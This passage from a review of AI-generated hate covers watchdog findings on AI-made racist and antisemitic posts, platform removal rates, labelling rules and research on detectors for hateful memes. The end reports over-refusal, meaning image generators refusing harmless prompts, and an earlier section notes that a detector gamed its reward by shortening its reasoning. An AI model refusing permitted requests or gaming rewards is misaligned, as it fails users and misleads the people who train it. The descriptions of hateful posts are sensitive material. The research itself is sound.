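Familiarity with a story raised recall by only about four points, and most of the improvement from training carried over to new stories. Before training, the model caught 25.9% of the full test set, though Leng and colleagues don't give its earlier recall on the 25 unseen stories alone. After training, recall on the unseen stories was similar for all three generators, between 75.1% and 77.6%.

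The unseen stories are still closely related to the familiar ones, since all came from one message board in the same two weeks, and the same team turned them into prompts and wrote the harmless versions. If the team's hateful stories tend to end with a certain kind of remark, or its harmless ones with an unusually cheerful one, the model could have learned that pattern from the first 30 stories and used it on the other 25. Stories written by other people, especially about groups that rarely appear in this collection, would be a better test, and Leng and colleagues call for a test with entirely new narratives.

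## AI-made hate on social platforms

The tests of animal pictures and picture stories used requests written by researchers, so they can't show whether other people make and post such content or whether it finds an audience. Several monitoring groups have looked for it on real accounts. Most of the posts they describe are short videos rather than captioned pictures, but many combine elements in the same ways.

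### Monkeys, snakes and a smirk

*Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, a 2025 article by the American media watchdog Media Matters, describes a TikTok video of monkeys climbing over an aeroplane. The caption presents this as an AI's idea of the average flight with a particular budget airline. Neither the monkeys nor the caption refers to any group of people, but viewers saw the racist meaning. A comment that took the monkeys to be Black people had more than 2,000 likes, and the video had 835,300 views. Chu and colleagues left apes out of their tests, so their recall figures don't cover the animals in this video.

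The videos mainly targeted Black people, but they also targeted other groups. One shows an Asian man offering customers cat and dog dishes (206,900 views), and another shows a South Asian man running away from soap and a shower head (1.2 million). Others show characters presented as Latin American immigrants announcing that they don't want to work. The racism is explicit in the most popular video, which has 14.2 million views and shows a white police officer shooting at someone for being Black.

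The largest collection concerns Muslims in India. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) covers 1,326 AI-made posts from 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers chose accounts that regularly post hate, so the total is a poor guide to Indian social media in general. Some pictures show snakes wearing skullcaps. Others show violence in the gentle style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts peaked in March 2025, when that style was in fashion. The Center argues that the style makes violent hate more palatable to young people. This is plausible, but the Center's evidence is the posts and their popularity, not a test of viewers.

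In Germany, the Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) examines a far-right Instagram account with 24,000 followers. Its pictures, which the monitors presume are AI-made, show white people as proud and dignified, and migrants as aggressive or smiling cynically. A single picture of a man smiling cynically demeans nobody, so the pattern is noticeable only across many of the account's pictures, much like a generator's stereotyped defaults. The monitors also found Islamist and conspiracist accounts using AI pictures, some of which depict large resistance movements, but they give only examples and don't report how common such pictures are.

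### The 307 posts

The most detailed figures come from *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) by CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online and reports posts to platforms. CyberWell used automated detection, keyword searches and manual review to find 307 AI-made antisemitic posts, mostly in English, from January 2025 to February 2026. Together they had more than 30 million views. One Instagram account that specialises in fake news reports made about 17 of the posts and received 18.6% of the views.

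All but about five of the posts (98.4%) date from June 2025 or later, and CyberWell calls that month a turning point. A rise then is likely, because Google had released its video generator Veo 3 on 20 May and Israel and Iran were at war in June. CyberWell had also been tracking AI-made posts since late 2023, so it didn't just start looking in June. But an AI-made song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv spread across every major platform around the same time, and copies of it make up a significant share of the dataset. Copies of a known song are much easier to find than new material, so 98.4% is a poor measure of how sharp the rise was.

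CyberWell found that support for violence against Jews was more than twice as common in this dataset as in its 2025 collection of antisemitic posts. The popularity of one song during a war may explain more of this difference than the use of AI does.

The 307 posts can't be used to estimate how common such content is, because CyberWell searched for hateful posts instead of randomly sampling what people watched. Large view counts don't solve this. The OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025) lists a Guardian article about anti-immigrant material "among" AI-made content with billions of views, but that figure covers all of the AI-made content.

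Identifying which generator made a post is also hard. CyberWell's analysts relied on platform labels, watermarks, captions and visible flaws. Media Matters inferred that clips were made with Veo 3 partly from their length, since the generator was limited to eight seconds at the time. Visible flaws become rarer as generators improve, so a count that depends on them could fall while the actual number of AI-made posts rises.

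A third unknown is whether AI added to the total amount of hate or replaced older ways of making it. CyberWell traced one joke, that some object "was promised" to Jews 3,000 years ago, through several formats. It appeared as a written comment in January 2025. By July, people were using Veo 3 to make videos of it. In one, an Orthodox Jewish man leaves a shop without paying and says that the groceries were promised to his people. In December, someone wrote the joke under news of the Bondi Beach shooting to mock a murdered rabbi. AI clearly gave the joke a new format, but no one knows whether the people who made the videos would otherwise have posted a cruder version or nothing.

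### How much the platforms removed

The counts below are calculated from CyberWell's percentages.

| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67.0% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| Total | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

CyberWell suggests that TikTok did best because it has the clearest rules on AI-made content, which explicitly ban hate speech even when AI made the post. Clear rules may help, but a comparison of four companies can't separate their effect from that of other differences between the companies. For example, CyberWell is a trusted partner of TikTok, Meta and YouTube, whose moderators receive its reports. It flagged the Tel Aviv song for removal on every platform, but doesn't say how many of the 195 removals followed its own reports. X also often limits a post's visibility instead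 of deleting it, and those posts count as still up.

There is no sign here that platforms remove AI-made hate more readily than other hate. The overall removal rate is higher than the 52.5% that CyberWell found for antisemitic posts of all kinds in 2025, but X supplied only 8% of the AI-made posts, compared with 37% of the posts in CyberWell's 2025 collection. If X's share were 37% here too, and the rates for X and for the other platforms combined stayed the same, the overall rate would fall to about 50%.

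These rates also don't measure a detector's recall, because a platform may remove a post after an automatic check, a user's report or a message from CyberWell. Outside monitors can't find a video that the platform blocks within seconds of upload. A platform with excellent automatic checks could therefore score badly, since monitors see only the posts those checks missed.

Other samples give very different results. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate notes that 187 of the Indian posts were reported to the platforms, and only one, on X, had been removed by the time of writing. In April 2026 the Anti-Defamation League said that Instagram had left up 93% of the hateful and extremist posts the League's researchers reported, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta's 67% removal rate in the table therefore applies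 only to one set of posts, many of them violent, found by an organisation with a direct line to the company.

### Removed, but when?

A removal rate treats a post deleted after ten views the same as one deleted after a million. What matters to the people under attack is how many views the removal prevented. If post $i$ got $v_i$ views and would have got $V_i$ had it stayed up, the share of views prevented is

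$$1-\frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_i V_i}.$$

Outsiders can record $v_i$ if they find the post in time, but they can only guess $V_i$. CyberWell doesn't publish removal times either, but it reports that violent posts often stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of views.

CyberWell's figures fit its conclusion that much of the removal came late, though they allow only a rough check. The platforms removed 87.3% of the about 102 posts that glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews, but only about 52% of the other 205. If removal had usually come early, the violent posts should have had fewer views than the others, unless they were much more popular to begin with. They averaged about 100,000 views each, and the others about 98,000. However, a few very popular posts can dominate these averages, and Facebook and Instagram count views only for videos.

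Hateful videos are harder to remove early when several accounts share copies. CyberWell found at least three TikTok accounts sharing videos watermarked with the same creator's name, and such videos kept circulating after platforms acted against individual accounts.

### What stayed up

Of the 112 posts that were still online, only about 13 glorified, justified or called for violence. The rest mostly relied on coded language, mockery or stereotypes, and some had hashtags such as "#satire" or a note that the video was for educational purposes. This roughly fits the laboratory tests, in which detectors do worst when they have to infer the insult.

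CyberWell wants platforms to judge the post itself and not accept such disclaimers as an excuse. That seems right, because anyone can add a hashtag, but moderators would still have to recognise genuine satire.

A post's meaning may also come from something the platform's checks don't examine. *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), by the Nexus Project, an American group that studies antisemitism, describes creators who keep a post vague and let commenters fill in the rest. It also describes posts that pair a spoken tutorial on raw milk with antisemitic pictures. A detector that relates pictures to words might catch the tutorial, but it couldn't catch the vague post at upload, because the comments that complete it don't exist yet. The platform would have to check the post again later along with its comments, especially any the creator has pinned.

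### A new account on Instagram

The Nexus Project also tested what Instagram recommends. Its researchers opened a new account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The top result was an AI-made video in which Jews appear to worship the Antichrist. Within an hour, nearly everything in the feed was antisemitic. The researchers reported some videos, and Instagram quickly replied that they didn't break its rules.

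In *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) reports getting similar search results, including an AI-made video of a blood-covered, satanic figure in a place of worship. A week later she tried again with a new account, described in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*. She opened some hateful posts but didn't like any posts or follow any accounts. Within 20 minutes, antisemitic posts appeared in her home feed, along with posts disparaging Black and Muslim people.

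These tests show how quickly Instagram responds to a little interest in hateful videos, but not what a typical user sees, because the testers kept watching or opening such posts and used only a few accounts. The tests also give little indication of how much of the content AI made, because the feed in the second test included Hitler's speeches and clips of a living extremist. The Nexus Project argues that cheap AI videos let creators try many versions until one becomes popular, which would make recommendations and generators worse together than either alone, but nobody has measured that effect.

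### Meta's rules and how it enforces them

Meta's written rules against hate remain fairly strict. In its November 2026 reply to the Nexus Project, the company said it had not dropped any of its protections against antisemitism and called parts of the group's findings inaccurate.

The bigger change was in enforcement. Since January 2025, Meta has mostly reserved automatic searches for severe violations such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and it relies on users to report much of the rest. It wanted to stop removing so many harmless posts, including some by Jewish users speaking out against antisemitism. A better detector for compositional hate would therefore achieve little unless Meta also ran it on posts nobody had reported. Recommendations make the problem worse because they tend to show hateful posts to people who enjoy them and are unlikely to report them.

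Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and acted on 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. The Jerusalem Post reported that Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, told an Australian public inquiry in July 2026 that he didn't know why the number had fallen. The obvious explanation is that Facebook searched less for hate speech, though narrower rules or fewer hateful posts would also lower the count.

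Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms has stayed the same since 2025. If so, AI-made hate may have largely replaced older kinds instead of adding to them. But if Meta counts only violations of its current rules, the figure would no longer include posts that the old rules banned but the new ones allow. The claim also depends on Meta's ability to recognise implicit hate when it measures prevalence, and implicit hate is hard for detectors to identify.

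Enforcement methods may change again. In October 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, was collecting comments on using large language models in moderation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*.

### What an AI label can do

One of CyberWell's examples is a TikTok video of a squirrel dressed as a religious Jewish man, stealing a bag of money from a bank. TikTok had correctly labelled it as AI-generated, but the label didn't make the video any less insulting, since no viewer would have thought the scene was real.

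A label helps more when the hate depends on people believing the picture. After the Bondi Beach shooting, a Facebook user posted an AI-made image of one of the victims smiling while a woman painted blood on his face, as if he had faked his injuries. If viewers know the image is artificial, it no longer works as evidence. Jewish Insider (2026), citing a study by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, describes an AI-made "rabbi" on Instagram who spreads conspiracy theories about Jews to more than 1.4 million followers. With a label, his words would still be false and hostile, but they would no longer seem to come from a Jewish authority.

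An official AI label might even make some of these jokes more effective. Several of the TikTok videos that Media Matters found have captions that present the stereotype as the AI's own opinion, and some commenters played along. A label could seem to confirm that a neutral machine had reached this conclusion, though no study has tested whether viewers react that way.

Most platform rules on AI-made content deal with deception. TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-made scenes and people. X stops sharing advertising revenue for 90 days with users who post undisclosed AI-made images of armed conflict. Users can follow both rules and still post hate. TikTok's hate policy has a more relevant rule, which keeps demeaning stereotypes out of its main recommended feed. This limits a post's audience without TikTok having to decide whether to delete it, but TikTok must first recognize the stereotype.

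EU law now requires labels too. Since 2 August 2026, companies that make or use AI have had to label content that looks authentic but isn't (Constantin, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026). A duty to mark AI-made text, images, audio and video by technical means took effect on 2 December, along with a ban on intimate deepfakes (iMagazine, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami*, 2026). The August duty would cover the fake photograph from Bondi Beach better than the squirrel, which doesn't look authentic. The December duty is broader, but both concern where a picture came from, not whether it demeans anyone.

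Technical marks could still help against hate. Once moderators have judged a video hateful, a platform could use the video's watermark to find copies on other accounts, as CyberWell did by hand with the creator's name. Platforms could also count how many of the hateful posts they remove carry a mark, and publish the figure each quarter. The figure would understate AI's share, because some AI-made posts would have no readable mark, but it would be a much better basis for judging trends than a few hundred posts found by searching.

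## Training detectors to read picture and text together

A platform that wants to check every upload, including posts nobody reports, needs a detector that takes little compute and uses the picture and caption together. Researchers can train one on labelled memes. HateSieve, a small filter that Su and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is one example. Newer detectors are much larger models trained in several stages.

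### A harmless and a hateful partner for each meme

A detector can learn a lot from pairs of nearly identical memes with opposite labels. Annotators made such pairs by hand for the Hateful Memes dataset, but this is slow, so HateSieve generates them automatically.

The program first removes the caption from the picture and fills in the area it covered. For a harmless partner, a VLM writes a positive description of the picture, and Stable Diffusion XL draws a new picture from it. For a hateful partner, the program takes the picture and text of a tweet from a collection of hateful tweets, choosing the one whose picture has the CLIP embedding closest to the original's. A partner can also keep half of the original meme, for example by pairing the same photograph with a new caption.

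Training uses these memes in groups of three, called triplets. Each contains the original, a "like" example with the same label and an "unlike" example with the opposite label. The model turns each meme into a list of numbers, and the triplet loss compares the distances between the lists:

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ d_{\text{like}}-d_{\text{unlike}}+\varepsilon\bigr).$$

Suppose the like example is 0.6 away from the original, the unlike example is 0.9 away, and the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The loss is then $0.6-0.9+0.5=0.2$. The original is closer to the like example, but only by 0.3, so training continues to adjust the model. The loss reaches zero once the unlike example is at least 0.5 farther away than the like example.

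HateSieve's choice of hateful partners may favour open hate. The tweets came from a search for 51 hate terms, so their text is often offensive without the picture. The program can combine half of the original with half of a hateful tweet, but only if a filter that checks text alone or pictures alone has flagged the half it keeps. It therefore cannot deliberately build a hateful partner from two harmless parts. When the original meme is harmless, the model may only need to detect a slur in the unlike example to bring the loss to zero.

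Hateful originals can teach the detector more. If the hate in the original is compositional, the unlike example may be the same photograph with a harmless caption, which is very close to a confounder meme. But the harmless captions are all positive descriptions, which could teach the same shortcut as the descriptive captions in Hateful Memes. The examples also lean towards open hate, since 33,844 of the 42,344 triplets come from the tweets and only 8,500 from Hateful Memes. Su and colleagues don't give separate test scores for compositional and open hate, which would show how much this matters.

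### Linking parts of the picture to words

HateSieve uses CLIP without changing it. CLIP divides a picture into square patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch and each word. HateSieve joins these lists into one sequence and passes it through six layers of self-attention, in which every patch and word can draw on all the others. Item $i$, which may be a patch or a word, gives item $j$ the weight

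$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\bigl(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}{\sum_m \exp\bigl(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}.$$

The model learns the transformations that produce the lists $q$ and $k$, each of length $d$. Each layer uses the weights to mix information from the whole sequence into each item. In the unkind skunk meme, a patch showing the skunk can give a large weight to "smell", and its new list can then represent the skunk and the remark together.

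HateSieve also uses the same weights to mark the hateful parts of a meme. It averages them over the six layers, then scores each patch by its average weight on the words, and each word by its average weight on the patches. It highlights the top-scoring words. Another program outlines the objects in the picture, and HateSieve keeps those with high scores.

Su and colleagues had three people and GPT-4V rate HateSieve's highlighting on 100 memes, and the people and GPT-4V both preferred it to the highlighting from two older VLMs. However, the weights behind the highlighting measure how strongly the model connects two parts of a meme, and it connects parts of harmless memes too. In a manual check of about 300 memes, HateSieve highlighted the right target in all 12 homophobic memes but labelled only six of them correctly.

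### How HateSieve compared with models of its time

Su and colleagues added a classifier and tested HateSieve on 2,000 memes from the final round of the Hateful Memes Challenge, 750 of them hateful. The table includes macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes.

| Detector | Parameters trained | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCLIPper, large version | 1.12 billion | 74.5% | 70.2% |
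| HateSieve | 3.6 million | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4V | none | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| CLIP with a simple classifier | 0.65 million | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, fine-tuned | 65.7 million | 66.3% | 63.3% |

HateSieve's lead over GPT-4V in macro-F1 is too small to mean much, but it is useful that such a small model can match a large commercial one. Training took about four hours on a single graphics card, plus ten minutes for the classifier. HateSieve has a larger lead over the small version of CLIP that it builds on, at 4.5 points in accuracy and 9 in macro-F1.

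General VLMs soon overtook it on accuracy. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, Van and Wu (2025) gave GPT-4o a written definition of hate and told it to consider the picture, the text and the two together. It reached 76.9% accuracy on the final-round memes without any training on the dataset.

### Background knowledge first, verdict second

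A detector that connects the picture to the caption may still lack information about the event or stereotype behind a meme. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProKDA, a training method from September. ProKDA imitates how human annotators learn the job, by studying background material before they label anything and then reviewing difficult cases.

1. GPT-4o receives each training meme with its correct label and target. It looks up one or two topics on Wikipedia, then explains what the text conveys, what the picture conveys and how they work together. The detector, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, learns to write these explanations.
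2. The detector learns to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a meme is hateful.
3. It reviews the training memes on which it was less than 60% confident.

The third stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer is the correct label and the worse one is its opposite. If $o$ is the model's current odds of giving the correct label, and $o_0$ is the odds at the start of the stage, the loss is

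$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{o}{o_0}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls as the odds of the correct label rise.

Xu and colleagues tested different combinations of the stages on 1,000 Hateful Memes examples, half of them hateful.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
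| None | 63.4% |
| Explanations and verdicts together | 72.0% |
| Verdicts only | 75.6% |
| Verdicts, then difficult cases | 80.4% |
| Background, then verdicts | 81.9% |
| Background, verdicts, then difficult cases | 83.5% |

The full ProKDA method comes close to the 84.7% that trained annotators scored in 2020. Learning the background first added 6.3 points without the review of difficult cases and 3.1 points with it, so the two stages partly fix the same errors. ProKDA also reached 83.1% on a dataset of misogynous memes and 80.3% on memes about the LGBTQ+ movement.

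The Wikipedia search happens only during training, so the finished detector has to judge a new meme from what it has already learned and can't look up an event from last week. It also misses some very indirect insults. In one example, the caption mentions vegetable soup and the picture shows people with intellectual disabilities, but the model didn't connect the word "vegetable" with the people.

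Three master's students rated the soundness of the model's explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with explanations written by people. The average rating rose from 2.14 for the untrained model to 3.67 for ProKDA. But the detector outputs a one-word verdict and generates an explanation only when given a separate instruction, so the explanation may not be the reason for the verdict.

### Rewarding written reasoning

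Another approach uses reinforcement learning, which has the model reason in writing before each verdict and rewards it for good answers. Chu and colleagues trained their small detector of hateful animal pictures this way. In June 2026, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues applied the approach to captioned memes in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*.

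Their model, Qwen3-VL 8B, first learns from worked examples. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in these examples, with the correct labels available to it. The model then writes 16 answers to each meme, and a formula scores them. The correct label and the right format earn up to 0.35 each, similarity to a reference explanation earns up to 0.12, and the last 0.18 depends on the length of the reasoning and the explanation. Training compares each answer's reward $R_k$ with the group's average $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$:

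$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely. If 12 of the 16 answers have the correct label and their rewards are otherwise equal, $A_k$ is about +0.6 for the correct answers and about −1.7 for the wrong ones. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that meme.

Without a reward for the length of its reasoning, the model wrote less and less while its total reward kept rising. Kmainasi and colleagues stopped the decline by adding a reward for reaching a minimum length. This prevents empty reasoning, but a length rule doesn't measure whether the extra words are useful.

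The finished detector reached 82.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.80 on the same 2,000 memes that Su and colleagues used. It caught 72.9% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. If 1% of memes were hateful and these rates stayed the same, fewer than 6% of the memes it flagged would be hateful. Its accuracy isn't directly comparable with ProKDA's 83.5%, because ProKDA's test set had a larger share of hateful memes.

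Reinforcement learning accounts for less than three percentage points of this accuracy. The model had already reached 79.2% after training on the worked examples, and a closely related model trained only to output labels reached 78.0%. Kmainasi and colleagues mostly report one training run per version, so small differences may be due to chance.

Learning to write explanations doesn't automatically make a detector more accurate. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a model that learned explanations and verdicts together scored 72.0%, compared with 75.6% for one that learned only verdicts. In Kmainasi and colleagues' tests, a model that learned both labels and explanations scored 77.0%, a point less than one that output only labels. Describing the content before judging it did help with picture stories, but a model with no special training wrote those descriptions. The benefit seems to depend on what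 the model learns to write and when, and no one has tested the different arrangements on the same model and data.

### New subjects, later months and other cultures

These accuracy figures come from memes that closely resemble the training memes, but platforms constantly receive new ones. HateSieve reached 83.6% on memes about COVID-19 when Su and colleagues trained its classifier on such memes, but 72.5% when they trained it on Hateful Memes. When they trained it on memes about American politics, it reached 63.7% on Hateful Memes, where labelling every meme harmless would score 62.5%.

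In May, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*. They built MuPHI, a dataset of 1,630 generated pictures with text printed on them. The harmful ones involve hate, physical harm, pornography or fraud, and the harm comes from the combination of picture and text. They trained three detectors on each of four datasets. In the table, the first number in each cell is macro-F1 on new memes from the training dataset, and the second is the average on the other three datasets.

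| Training data | ProCap | RGCL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 89.6 / 41.8 | 90.2 / 37.7 | 91.6 / 59.6 |
| Hateful Memes | 61.2 / 41.3 | 58.8 / 31.7 | 62.1 / 64.2 |
| COVID-19 memes | 80.8 / 46.2 | 76.2 / 42.6 | 76.9 / 62.7 |
| US politics memes | 88.1 / 55.3 | 89.5 / 39.4 | 64.2 / 62.6 |

The two specialised detectors, ProCap and RGCL, did badly on unfamiliar datasets. The general VLM did better, but its score still fell 32 points from MuPHI to the other datasets. Some of this poor performance comes from differences in how the datasets define harm, rather than from a failure to understand new memes. For example, learning to recognise fraud in MuPHI does little to help a detector classify memes about politicians.

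Saha and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a different reward. A separate model checked whether the detector's reasoning connected the picture with the text, and whether the evidence supported the verdict. When they trained the detector on any of the datasets except Hateful Memes, all 27 results on unfamiliar datasets were better than with ordinary training on labels, by 2.5 points on average.

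Training on Hateful Memes had the opposite effect. With the new reward, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's macro-F1 rose from 60.4 to 78.5 on Hateful Memes but fell from 66.5 to 49.6 on MuPHI. Saha and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes caused the drop. Kmainasi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also trained on Hateful Memes, so their scores of over 80% may partly reflect learned patterns that don't help on other datasets. Without training on either dataset, GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 on MuPHI but only 71.7 on Hateful Memes, about the same as HateSieve. Some memes in the older dataset depend on obscure cultural references, which may also lower GPT-5.5's score.

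A detector might generalise better if it learned how people design hateful memes. In *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected memes that at least three of five VLMs had misjudged. They used a larger model to infer the steps someone might have taken to design each meme, and stored these steps in a "design concept graph". One recurring idea is to take a problem that anyone can have and attach it to a particular group. When their detector, RepMD, receives a new meme, it finds similar ideas in the graph and gives them to a VLM as guidance.

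With this guidance, GPT-4o's average accuracy on five types of harmful meme rose from 69.4% to 82.3%. It was 80.0% when the graph left out the type being tested. Three earlier detectors lost 19.5 points on average in the same comparison. The five types include sarcasm and general offensiveness, so the figures cover more than hate.

Jiang and colleagues also built graphs from one quarter's Twitter memes in 2025 and tested them on the next quarter's. GPT-4o scored 65%, 65% and 78% in the three tests, compared with 60%, 66% and 80% when the graph came from the same quarter as the test memes. These results give no sign that graphs become less useful after a quarter, but each test had only 100 memes, so each figure is uncertain by eight or nine points, and three months is a short time for a joke to change.

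Platforms have plenty of new memes without labels, and Kmainasi and colleagues tried training a detector on some of them. The detector generated several answers for each meme, and training rewarded the majority answer. On Hateful Memes, recall fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. The detector was already biased towards "harmless", and rewarding its majority answers strengthened that bias.

The method raised macro-F1 on Arabic memes slightly, from 0.597 to 0.612. The unlabelled Arabic memes came from the same kinds of sources as the test memes, while the unlabelled English ones came from other datasets. However, the Arabic test is about propaganda, and its four labels don't include hate. The researchers also wrote all the model's instructions in English. The result shows that the training method can work in another language, but testing cultural transfer would require hateful memes from different countries,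 labelled by people who understand the references.

### Warning an image generator

Jiang and colleagues also used their graph in DCG-Guard, a system that protects an image generator. A large VLM compares a request with the graph before the generator starts. If it detects a harmful design, it can replace the biased part of the request with something harmless or add an instruction not to draw it.

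In a test of 52 harmful requests, the open generator Qwen-Image produced 33 images without DCG-Guard and 3 with it. For misogyny, the count fell from 8 of 10 requests to 1, but for openly toxic material the generator produced only 1 image even without DCG-Guard.

The paper counts images and automatically scores how closely they resemble the original memes, but it reports no human ratings of whether the images were hateful. The similarity score fell for most types, but a picture can look very different from the original and still convey the same insult. The paper also doesn't report a test on harmless requests, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored better than DCG-Guard.

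Only six people, with different levels of experience, tested the graph as an aid for moderators, using ten memes. Its guidance saved them roughly 15 to 30 seconds per meme. All ten memes were harmful, so the test can't show whether the guidance would also persuade people that a harmless meme was hateful.

### Rewriting a hateful meme

Chu and colleagues rewrote scenes of animals as scenes of people to expose the hate in them. Van and Wu had GPT-4o remove the hate from memes, for people who want to share a joke without insulting anyone. GPT-4o first identifies whether the hate comes from the picture, the text or the combination. It then writes a new caption, or describes a new picture and chooses one from a collection of harmless images.

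Van and Wu tried this on 490 hateful memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. When GPT-4o attributed the hate to the combination of picture and text, they made two versions, one with a new caption and one with a new picture, which brought the total to 631 rewrites. Seven experts in AI and social science judged the results. At least three of them judged each meme, and the majority vote decided. For comparison, the team made a version of each meme with either the picture or the text replaced at random.

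| Judged by majority vote | GPT-4o chose the part | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| No longer hateful | 88.4% | 60.2% |
| Picture and text make sense together | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| Both | 68.8% | 41.8% |

GPT-4o attributed the hate to the text alone in 280 of the 490 memes, to the picture alone in 38, to each of the two separately in 31, and to the combination in only 141. This is surprising, because in the original test set the hate came from the combination in four out of five hateful memes. If GPT-4o was wrong, the error would often not matter, since a new caption can remove compositional hate too. But if most of the hate did come from the combination, random replacement should have worked in far more than 60% of cases. Perhaps GPT-4o is right that many of the captions are hateful by themselves, or perhaps a new picture often leaves the insult intact.

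The experts didn't have to judge whether the rewritten meme was still funny or whether the person who posted it would accept the change. Someone who hadn't noticed the insult might welcome a suggestion, but anyone who meant it could still post the original. Rewrites also failed more often when GPT-4o had attributed the hate to the combination of picture and text, with 17.7% of them still hateful. A platform that offered rewrites would therefore have to check the rewrites too.

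## False alarms, disputed labels and refused harmless requests

Researchers tested most of the detectors above on sets in which roughly a third to a half of the items were hateful. The share is far smaller on a large platform, so most of the posts a filter blocks there can be harmless, even if it catches nearly all the hateful ones.

### How many blocks would be correct

Suppose one item in 1,000 is hateful, though the real share depends on the platform and its definition of hate. The table applies this rate to a million items, using three published results, two from Leng and colleagues' work on picture stories and one from Chu and colleagues' work on animals.

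| Method | Recall | FPR | Hateful items blocked | Harmless items blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the whole session | 97.3% | 1.82% | 973 | about 18,200 | 5% |
| Describe the story, then judge | 80.2% | 0.3% | 802 | about 3,000 | 21% |
| Rewrite animals as people, then judge | 92.7% | 0.082% | 927 | about 820 | 53% |

The session monitor has the highest recall but by far the lowest precision. It would stop about 19 harmless sessions for each hateful one, so an operator should let it block automatically only if missing one hateful story is worse than stopping 19 harmless sessions. The ratio of harmless to hateful stops is about 4 for describing and judging, and slightly under 1 for rewriting.

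These figures are rough. The monitor's 1.82% comes from two errors among 110 harmless cases, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 30%. The rewriting method made three errors among 3,650 pictures, mostly easy everyday scenes, so its precision could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The table isn't a ranking, because the methods judge different things (sessions, finished stories and single pictures).

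With one hateful item in 100, as in the earlier examples, the three precision figures would be 35%, 73% and 92%. But a platform can't measure what share of its items are hateful by counting what a detector flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes a system for labelling samples of posts with a language model, notes that most of the error comes from false alarms when violations are rare. In the example above, describing and judging would flag 0.38% of all items, nearly four times the 0.1% that are hateful.

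If one item in 1,000 is hateful, the rewriting method would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for nine in ten of its blocks to be correct. To be 95% confident that it met that rate, testers would have to run it on roughly 29,000 harmless pictures without a single false alarm.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, much higher than any figure in the table. Meta measures this by having people relabel samples of its enforcement decisions, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. The figures cover all of Meta's rules, so precision for hate alone could be quite different.

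Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. The percentage is small because it is a share of everything people posted, and 0.1% of 200 billion items would be 200 million wrong removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the number of false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less content will naturally make fewer wrong removals.

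### Harmless requests that generators refuse

The best measurements of over-blocking in image generation are from 2025. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write harmless prompts that look risky and a harmful counterpart for each. One harmless idea in the discrimination category was a Buddhist monk who tries to walk through a brick wall and leaves a chalk outline. The table shows how often five generators refused the prompts in that category.

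| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 1.0% |
| DALL·E 3, developer API | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 34.5% | 58.8% |

The generators were only about 1.5 to 2 times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a harmless one, except for Stable Diffusion, which refused almost nothing. Across all nine of the benchmark's categories, generators that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.90).

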